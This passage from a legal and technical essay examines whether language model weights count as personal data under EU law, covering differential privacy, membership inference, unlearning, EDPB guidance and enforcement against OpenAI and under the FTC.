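Differential privacy avoids this problem because its guarantee applies to the training process and does not depend on which attacks the developer tried. During training, the program caps each example's influence on the weights and adds random noise, so that no single example can have a clearly detectable effect on them.

Differential privacy compares two training runs, one with a person's record and one without it. Training adds random noise, so each run could produce many different models. Under the strictest version, pure differential privacy, including the record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718 and the developer chooses ε (epsilon). A smaller epsilon means more noise and stronger protection.

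This limits how much anyone can learn about whether the developer used Anna's record. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it did, or odds of 1 to 99. Seeing the model multiplies these odds by at most e^ε. At ε = 1, they rise to at most 2.718 to 99, a probability of about 2.7 percent. At ε = 8, the factor is 2,981, and the probability can reach about 97 percent.

| Epsilon | Odds rise at most | A belief of 1% can reach | A belief of 50% can reach |
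|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1-fold | 1.1% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7-fold | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4-fold | 6.9% | 88% |
| 4 | 55-fold | 36% | 98% |
| 8 | 2,981-fold | 97% | 99.97% |

These are upper limits, and a real attacker may do far worse. But at epsilon 8 the guarantee rules out almost nothing, so the developer would have to rely on attack tests again. According to Brännvall and colleagues, the American standards agency NIST reports that epsilon values below 1 are considered reasonable, that many organisations have used values between 1 and 20, and that values near 20 do not always protect people meaningfully. The researchers know of no data protection authority that has set a value.

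Unlike any attack test, a guarantee with a small epsilon covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, which matters when a developer has published a model's weights and cannot recall them. It also covers every kind of information, so it limits what the model can reveal about Anna's epilepsy as well as her email address, and nobody has to list the sentences that might identify her. Output C, the guess about her back, remains possible because it does not depend on her record. The EDPB also accepts such inferences.

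However, the guarantee covers only the protected record. If a client mentioned Anna's seizure on another website, that text is a separate record, and the model may learn about her epilepsy from it. The guarantee also depends on correct software. Developers can check for errors by attacking the model and comparing the result with the promised limit. An attack that reveals more than epsilon allows proves there is an error, but a failed attack does not rule one out.

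### Protecting a passage or a person

An epsilon means little until the developer says what counts as one record. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with one billion weights that Google trained entirely with differential privacy. The model's epsilon is at most 2, where one record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words.

Google also gives a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one in nine billion. Delta is a small probability with which the epsilon limit may fail. The 13 trillion tokens of training text make nearly 13 billion sequences, so a training process with this delta could in principle expose about one of them completely. This is the worst case under the definition, and there is no sign that VaultGemma does it.

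The choice of unit matters more, because one person's data can appear in several sequences. If Anna's post fits into one sequence and appears nowhere else, the guarantee for that sequence also covers her. But her forum may print her email address under every post she writes. Google also sampled some documents up to seven times, and it counts identical sequences as separate units. In the worst case, the epsilons of all the sequences containing a person's data add up. Someone with data in four sequences has a guarantee of only about epsilon 8, at which a belief of 1 percent can rise to 97 percent.

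A guarantee for each person would solve this, but the developer would first have to group all the text about that person. Hospitals can do this because their records carry patient numbers. A developer that scrapes the web usually doesn't know which pages are about the same person, so it may only be able to offer a guarantee for each passage.

Google also tested the model. It gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million samples of training text and checked whether the model continued with the next 50. It found no memorised text, although all the Gemma models trained without differential privacy had memorised a detectable amount. If the samples were random, then by the calculation above there could still be up to about three memorised passages in a million, or some 38,000 in the whole training set. The formal guarantee is valuable because it also covers the passages that Google didn't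 test.

The protection reduced the model's quality. On TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, VaultGemma answered 11.2 percent of questions correctly, compared with 39.8 percent for Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size trained without differential privacy. Google says VaultGemma is about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares how much of what the two models write is factually correct. VaultGemma averaged 43.2 percent on AI topics and 39.5 percent on science, compared with 51.9 and 50.4 percent for Gemma 3 1B. Gemma 3 also has a newer design, so privacy may not explain the whole difference.

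A developer might therefore reduce the risk of outputs A and B but get more false statements like output D. The GDPR also requires accuracy, so these false statements are a legal problem as well as a commercial one.

Many companies would prefer to use differential privacy only when they fine-tune an existing model. Google warns that this can create a false sense of security, because private fine-tuning does not remove what the original model memorised.

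### What membership inference can and cannot prove

Membership inference is an attack that guesses whether a record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that Anna could not use it to prove that a developer used her post. To convince a court, she would have to show that the attack rarely gives a positive result when a developer did not use the post. She would therefore need to know how the same model would have behaved if it had been trained without the post. She doesn't have the training data, and retraining a large model would be far too expensive.

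Researchers have tried to estimate this error rate in other ways. Some run the attack on text written after the developer finished collecting data, but newer text mentions different events, so the attack may only be distinguishing old text from new. Others use unpublished drafts of a published work. This fails because other people may have quoted or discussed the published version, and the model may have learned from what they wrote.

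Zhang and colleagues describe three methods that would work:

- **Random canaries:** Suppose the forum had attached a random nine-digit number to Anna's post. If the model ranks that number as the most probable of the billion possibilities, the chance of a coincidence is at most one in a billion.
- **Watermarks:** An author can add a hidden pattern to a text before publishing it and later test whether the model has picked it up.
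- **Extraction:** If the model reproduces a long passage, coincidence is practically impossible.

Anna took no precautions before she posted, so extraction is the only method she can use. It would work if the model reproduced several sentences of her post, but output B is short and may not share any wording with the post.

The developer is in a better position because it knows what it trained on. It can set aside a random part of the text before training, then check whether the attack can tell that part from the text used in training. This gives a sound error rate. The harder problem is that the attack may do poorly only because it is weak.

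The strongest attacks need reference models, which the tester trains with and without the records in question. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes this as prohibitive for large modern models, since a reliable result typically takes dozens. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper trained reference models for a leading attack called LiRA on more than 20 billion tokens and tested it on models with up to a billion weights. The attack worked, but in practical settings it scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its success was also not related in a simple way to other measures of privacy, so a developer can't infer from a low score that nobody could extract Anna's address.

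Laboratory tests also overstate how well attacks work in use. Suppose an attack correctly flags 20 percent of training records and wrongly flags 1 percent of other records. About 95 percent of its flags are correct if half the candidates were in the training data, but only about 17 percent are correct if one candidate in 100 was. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA's precision falls in this way for models that generalise well. It recommends using the attack to rank records by risk rather than to identify a small set of likely members.

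A developer could use such a ranking to delete the most exposed records and retrain the model, but this can expose other records that had been safe. This happened in an experiment cited by Brännvall and colleagues, in which researchers removed the most exposed tenth of the records and retrained the models.

### The lighter burden of the identifier standard

A developer that only has to show that its model doesn't reveal identifiers has a much easier job. It can search a sample of answers with software, check each match against the training text, and plant invented addresses and phone numbers to measure the software's detection limit. It doesn't need a list of people, a second model or assumptions about what a person's neighbours know.

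This test doesn't prove that identifiers are absent. If a million random answers contain none, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate of answers with identifiers is three in a million. A chatbot that gives 100 million answers a day could still give up to 300 that contain identifiers. Either standard would cause the same difficulty if it required the likelihood of disclosure to be insignificant for every person.

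Judging a sentence like output B is harder than checking an email address, because the tester needs facts about Anna that the sentence does not contain. Tests of the broader standard therefore work best on planted records, for which the tester knows all the facts. Differential privacy covers outputs A and B equally. But a developer that has to worry only about identifiers has little reason to accept a loss of quality like VaultGemma's, because it can remove most email addresses from the text before training.

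### What the German consultation produced

In summer 2025, Germany's federal data protection commissioner (BfDI) asked developers, researchers and other organisations how they handle personal data in language models. Its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* defines memorisation to include paraphrases as well as exact copies if they help to identify someone, so Output B would count. The BfDI also stated that there is generally too much training data to anonymise all of it reliably.

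In January 2026, two of its officials presented an evaluation of 30 responses, more than half of them from business (Bortnikov and Gosten 2026, *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*). One sixth held that language models are never anonymous, one sixth that they always are, and two thirds wanted a risk-based assessment. A public body in the first group named three conditions for anonymity: training data without personal data, technical measures such as differential privacy, and failed extraction attacks. It considered meeting them hardly realistic, so it treats language models as not anonymous.

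Of the respondents, 37 percent rated the risk of extraction as real or high and 27 percent as low. Others thought that safeguards reduce it or that it varies, and 9 percent did not regard extracted details as personal data, because the model generates them anew. The respondents knew several ways to estimate the risk, including simulated attacks, membership inference and calculating how likely a model is to reproduce a given text within a certain number of attempts. A third concluded from the results that the remaining risk is extremely small, while 28 percent said such tests provide little evidence about anonymity and another 28 percent said no tool finds every risk.

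The individual replies explain some of this disagreement. *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen* (2025), by the German internet industry's association, eco, compares using a trained model to using anonymised data, which would leave little to test. Pesch reached the opposite conclusion based on published extractions.

BfDI said in advance that the consultation would only gather information, and it did not set an epsilon, a required test or an acceptable rate of extraction. The most concrete proposal came from the digital policy association D64, whose *Konsultation zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen* (2025) suggests that developers could meet their duty of proof under Article 5(2) with bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding weaknesses. Developers would have to set and publish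 the criteria for success beforehand.

A bounty for extracting personal data would stop a developer from choosing only the tests that its model passes, and it would bring in people who want to break the model. But an unclaimed bounty shows only that no attack succeeded, possibly because few people tried. The developer could check how thorough the attempts were by adding details about invented people to the training text and counting how many of those people the participants recover.

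## What follows if a model counts as personal data

A developer that cannot prove its model is anonymous has to treat the weights as personal data. Much of the dispute over the definition of personal data is about the resulting duties, which are the main worry of many businesses that want a narrower definition.

### Duties attached to the weights

Anyone who stores, copies, hosts or publishes personal data needs a legal basis. Companies that train on web text usually rely on legitimate interest, under Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR. Under the EDPB's final *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), the interest must be lawful, clearly stated and present. The company must be unable to achieve it as effectively by less intrusive means, and the interests of the people concerned must not override it. The company must assess these conditions and document the result before it starts processing the data.

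A developer already has to do this assessment for training, so extending it to storing and running the model is not a large step. The duty is new for a website that hosts other people's weights. In December 2025 the CJEU held in *Russmedia* that the operator of an online marketplace was a controller for personal data in its users' advertisements and had to check them for sensitive data before publication. A court might not expect the same of a site that hosts models, because a moderator can't read a file of weights as they would an advertisement.

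Some duties apply only in particular situations. If someone steals the weights, the developer may have to report a personal data breach. If the developer copies the weights to a server outside the EU, the GDPR's rules on international transfers apply.

Health information is the hardest problem, because legitimate interest alone does not permit a company to process it. The company also needs an exception under Article 9, such as the one for information that people have manifestly made public themselves. That exception probably covers Anna's forum post, but not a client's remark about Anna's seizure on another website. If a model retained only the client's remark, nobody could lawfully store the weights under a strict reading of Article 9.

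### What Anna can ask for

Suppose Anna asks the developer to tell her what it holds about her, correct the false claim about a conviction, and erase the information about her epilepsy. The July 2026 draft of the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) repeats the rule in Article 11 of the GDPR that a controller with no need to identify people does not have to answer such requests unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible. Anna could, for example, send a link to her post. The exemption does not cover the right to object to processing.

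The developer can then search its training text and send her what it finds. It can also question the model about her and send the answers, but it cannot give her a complete list of what the weights retain.

Erasure is not automatic either. If the developer trained lawfully on the basis of legitimate interest, Anna would normally have to object on grounds relating to her own situation, and the developer could refuse if it had compelling reasons. In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB suggests measures that go further than the law requires. Developers could erase data even when no legal ground for erasure applies, wait between collecting data and training on it so that people can object, and let people report memorised data together with the prompt that reveals it. Reporting would help Anna only if she or someone she knows had come across the right prompt.

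### Removing one person from a trained model

The most reliable way to erase Anna is to delete her data from the training text and retrain the model. The new weights retain nothing about her, provided the developer also found and deleted what other people wrote about her. But Meta used about 31 million hours of graphics processor time to train the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, and no company could repeat that for every erasure request. A company could instead collect the requests and apply them all the next time it trained a model from scratch. Until then, the old weights and every downloaded copy would keep whatever they had retained.

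In *Machine Unlearning* (2019), Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a form of retraining that takes less computation. The developer divides the training data into, for example, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To erase Anna's post, it retrains only the model that was trained on it, which takes roughly a twentieth of the computation. However, each model learns from much less text, which usually makes the answers worse.

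Approximate removal, often called unlearning, adjusts the existing weights so that the model is less likely to produce the unwanted text. It needs far less computing, but the information may remain in the model. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested several methods on books and news articles. Methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities left an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they were meant to remove. When the researchers rounded the weights to four bits each, the figure rose to 83 percent, because the methods had changed the weights so little that rounding undid much of the change. Anyone who downloads a model can round its weights this way, and it is commonly done to run models on cheaper computers.

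Proving that unlearning has worked is also hard. The best test is to compare the model with one trained without Anna's data, but a developer that could afford to train that second model could use it instead of unlearning.

An output filter leaves the weights as they are and checks each answer before the user sees it. It is cheap, quick to install and effective against output A, because software can recognise Anna's exact email address. To stop output B, it would have to recognise every way of describing her. The developer could block her name instead. In late 2024, ChatGPT cut off any answer that was about to include certain names, among them that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor it had earlier falsely said went to prison for bribery. Such a filter would stop output D, but also every true statement that names Anna or anyone who shares her name. It would not protect her from someone who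 had the weights.

### Models trained unlawfully

Under the EDPB's opinion, an authority can fine a developer that had no legal basis for training, restrict its processing for a time or order it to erase the data it used unlawfully. If erasing part of the dataset is not possible, the authority can order the developer to erase all of it, or the model itself. Any such order has to be proportionate. The EDPB tells authorities to consider the risk to people, the gravity of the infringement, the amount of data and what is technically and financially feasible, including whether retraining would solve the problem.

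The opinion distinguishes three scenarios for what happens when someone uses the model afterwards:

| Scenario | Do the weights hold personal data? | Who uses the model? | Effect of the unlawful training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | The developer | Authorities decide case by case. An order to delete data also prevents its later use. |
| 2 | Yes | Another company | Authorities decide case by case, and ask whether the company checked how the developer trained the model. |
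| 3 | No, because the developer made the model anonymous | Either | Later use is unaffected, but authorities can still act against the training. |

In the first two scenarios, a user of the model who relies on legitimate interest must take the unlawful training into account when weighing that interest against Anna's.

A company that deploys someone else's model should check where the training data came from, for example whether it came from a data breach, and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. Authorities can expect a more detailed check where the model poses a greater risk to the people in the training data. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare that they comply with data protection law, and the EDPB considers this declaration relevant but not conclusive. Filters that the deploying company cannot remove or bypass may also count in its favour.

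For the freight company that summarises delivery contracts, this check would mean reading the developer's documentation and searching for rulings against the developer. That is not much work, but it would not reveal an undiscovered infringement. If the company's staff have no realistic way to extract personal data from the weights, the relative reading may make the check unnecessary.

The third scenario is open to criticism because a developer could scrape data unlawfully, make its model anonymous and then keep using it. But it also gives developers a strong reason to reduce memorisation, which protects Anna better than a fine would. The risk is that developers may claim anonymity on weak evidence.

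### The EDPB's draft rules on web scraping

Guidelines 03/2026 concern the stage before a model has weights. The EDPB thinks developers will rarely be able to get consent from everyone whose data they scrape, so most will rely on legitimate interest. In one of its examples, a developer uses only freely accessible text that people have manifestly made public, and leaves out copyrighted works whose owners have objected. The developer also limits memorisation, names its sources and makes it easier for people to exercise their rights. The EDPB says the balance of interests would generally favour this developer.

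Anna's expectations matter too. She could reasonably expect a developer to scrape her forum if it warned its members that others might, but not if it blocked scrapers and expressly ruled out AI training. The EDPB wants developers to skip sites that clearly object.

Developers should also use pattern-matching software to remove details with a fixed format, such as phone numbers, during or after collection. Identifier searches are therefore already one of several precautions under the GDPR.

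For sensitive data, the EDPB draws on the CJEU's 2019 ruling in GC and Others, which concerned search engines. The court held that the ban on processing such data applies to a search engine's operator only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which in practice means checking results when someone asks. The EDPB thinks that a developer may be able to rely on the same reasoning if four conditions are met:

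- What it does is relevantly similar to running a search engine.
- It collects sensitive data only incidentally, despite trying not to.
- It cannot readily tell how much sensitive data it has collected.
- It takes measures to prevent the data from spreading.

These measures include filtering the training text, deleting sensitive data on request, testing the model against extraction, filtering its answers and monitoring what it produces. The EDPB also expects developers to consider unlearning as the technique improves. Under this approach, a developer could keep a model that had retained the client's remark about Anna's seizure, as long as the developer worked to stop the model from repeating it. A developer that publishes its weights cannot add a filter later, so it would depend much more on making the remark hard to extract before release.

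The comparison with search engines is imperfect, since a developer cannot remove a fact from a model as easily as a search engine can remove a link. The draft acknowledges this, and the National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) welcomes the acknowledgement. The privacy organisation EPIC told the EDPB that the guidelines should go further. The consultation closed on 30 October 2026, and the EDPB can still change the text.

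### The member states' text on AI training

The Commission's Digital Omnibus would have written legitimate interest into the GDPR as a legal basis for AI. The member states initially opposed the new article, explicitly so in their compromise of 15 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. A later version also left it out, as Truth on the Market noted in June.

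By October they had changed their position, and their negotiating text now contains an Article 88bis that would let companies rely on legitimate interest, without asking for consent, to process personal data when they develop or operate AI. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. The right to object and a duty to put safeguards in place would apply to all processing for AI, whatever its legal basis.

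Sensitive data could remain in training data only if it was left there incidentally. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. The EDPB's draft is similar. A good filter might be enough for a hosted chatbot, but publishing weights from which people can extract the fact that Anna has epilepsy would arguably pass that information to third parties.

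Ireland, which held the Council presidency, defended the package on economic grounds. White quotes the Irish minister Thomas Byrne as saying the measures would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". His colleague Helen McEntee said they would make it easier to do business across Europe while maintaining high standards of privacy.

noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls the text a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. It argues that companies would automatically have an overriding interest, even in data that people entered in chats or on social media decades ago, and even if those people had never been their customers. In its view the safeguards add nothing, because the GDPR already requires them, and the main beneficiaries would be large American companies that have collected the most data.

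noyb is right that the right to object and the general duty to take safeguards already exist. Its claim that processing would be automatically lawful is more doubtful if, as Cornelißen reports, the balancing test remains. In that case, the article would mostly confirm what the EDPB's draft already allows careful developers to do. It would still help a developer in court, where the use of legitimate interest for training has been open to challenge.

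Opposition to letting organisations use personal data for AI without consent extends beyond campaigners. In a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Ireland's financial sector, 64 percent opposed it (Kitson, 2026, *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*). The sample is small and comes from one industry, but the respondents deal with the cost of compliance every day.

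### Italy's case against OpenAI

European enforcement has so far focused far more on how companies collect data and what they tell people than on model weights. The best-known case began in March 2023, when Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it about a month later, after giving people more information and a way to object to the use of their data for training.

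In December 2024 the Garante announced that it had fined OpenAI 15 million euros. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, had told people too little, had failed to report a data breach and had not checked users' ages. It also ordered a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times the company's revenue in Italy during the period in question.

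The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 while it considered OpenAI's appeal and, according to press reports, annulled it in March 2026. The Garante had passed its file to the Irish authority because OpenAI had meanwhile established itself in Ireland, and the Irish authority now leads oversight of OpenAI's compliance.

The Garante could act on the training of ChatGPT because the scraped text was clearly personal data, so it did not have to decide whether the model's weights were too. It did not order OpenAI to delete a model.

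### Model deletion in the United States

The FTC has ordered companies to delete models, although no federal law treats model weights as personal information. The agency relies mainly on its power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app. According to the FTC, it misled users about its use of face recognition and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts, despite promising to delete them. A 2021 settlement required it to delete the photos and any models or algorithms developed with them. In 2022 the company formerly known as Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms built on data that its weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a similar requirement in 2023 over face recognition in its shops.

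These orders depend on how a model was made rather than what it contains. The FTC did not have to extract any faces from Everalbum's model, and the company could not have kept the model by proving it anonymous. The FTC's approach is therefore much easier to enforce than the EDPB's test. It is also stricter in one respect, because anonymity generally protects a model's later use in the EDPB's third scenario.

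But the approach does little for Anna. The FTC has to show that a company broke the law, and a developer that openly scraped a public forum may not have deceived anyone. Anna also cannot demand deletion herself, because only the FTC can enforce the statute. The companies in these cases had fairly specialised models, and destroying a general model that millions of people use would be far more drastic.

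### A "law of everything"

The main objection to a broad definition of personal data takes its name from *The Law of Everything*, a 2018 paper by the legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova. She argued that as data analysis improves and sensors spread, almost any information will relate to an identifiable person. The GDPR's demanding rules would then apply to nearly everything, and nobody could comply with them.

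If one forum post can make a language model personal data, then a student who downloads the model to write code may need a legal basis for storing facts about strangers. The student will never see those facts and has no practical way to find them. Duties that nearly everyone breaks without noticing protect nobody, and authorities could enforce them arbitrarily.

One objection to a narrower definition is that it would leave people like Anna without a remedy. The identifier standard would do so, because output B contains no identifier. Anna could not ask even the operator of a chatbot to stop disclosing her epilepsy, and defamation law would not help her because the statement is true.

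Under the view that weights hold no personal data, Anna could still turn to the chatbot's operator, but she would lose her claim against a developer that had published the weights. She needs that claim most when the weights are public, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without filters, and she could not send a request to every downloader.

Purtova did not propose a narrower definition either. She wanted protection to eventually extend to all data processing, with duties that could be scaled up or down.

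### Grading the duties by risk

The GDPR already allows some of this. It requires controllers to choose safeguards according to the risk, and Article 11 excuses them from many individual requests when they cannot identify the people concerned. The EDPB expects different levels of checking from companies that deploy other developers' models, and its draft on scraping adjusts the ban on sensitive data to what a developer can do. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* reports that the member states also want the Commission to examine whether the requirements are proportionate for small and medium-sized companies.

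Under this grading, people who hold the same weights could have very different duties. The student might only have to avoid extracting personal data and passing it on. The freight company would keep records of who can use the model and how. The operator of a public chatbot would have to test for leaks and respond quickly when Anna complained. A developer that publishes weights would face the strictest testing, before release, because it cannot correct mistakes afterwards.

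Other duties are harder to apply by degree. A holder of personal data either has a legal basis or does not, and the same is true of an exception under Article 9. The CJEU softened the rule on sensitive data for search engines, but it has not decided whether AI developers can benefit. Article 88bis would settle part of this for AI without changing the definition of personal data. Schwartz and Solove's proposal to drop the rights of access and correction for people who are identifiable but not identified would also need legislation, and it would take away the rights Anna could use to find out what a developer holds about her.

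Grading would also create uncertainty. A company would know that the GDPR applies to its copy of a model, but not how much the law requires until an authority or court had judged a similar case. Large developers can pay lawyers to manage this uncertainty, but a small company might decide not to use the model. The EDPB could reduce the uncertainty by describing typical holders and what it expects from each, as it already does with examples in its draft on scraping.
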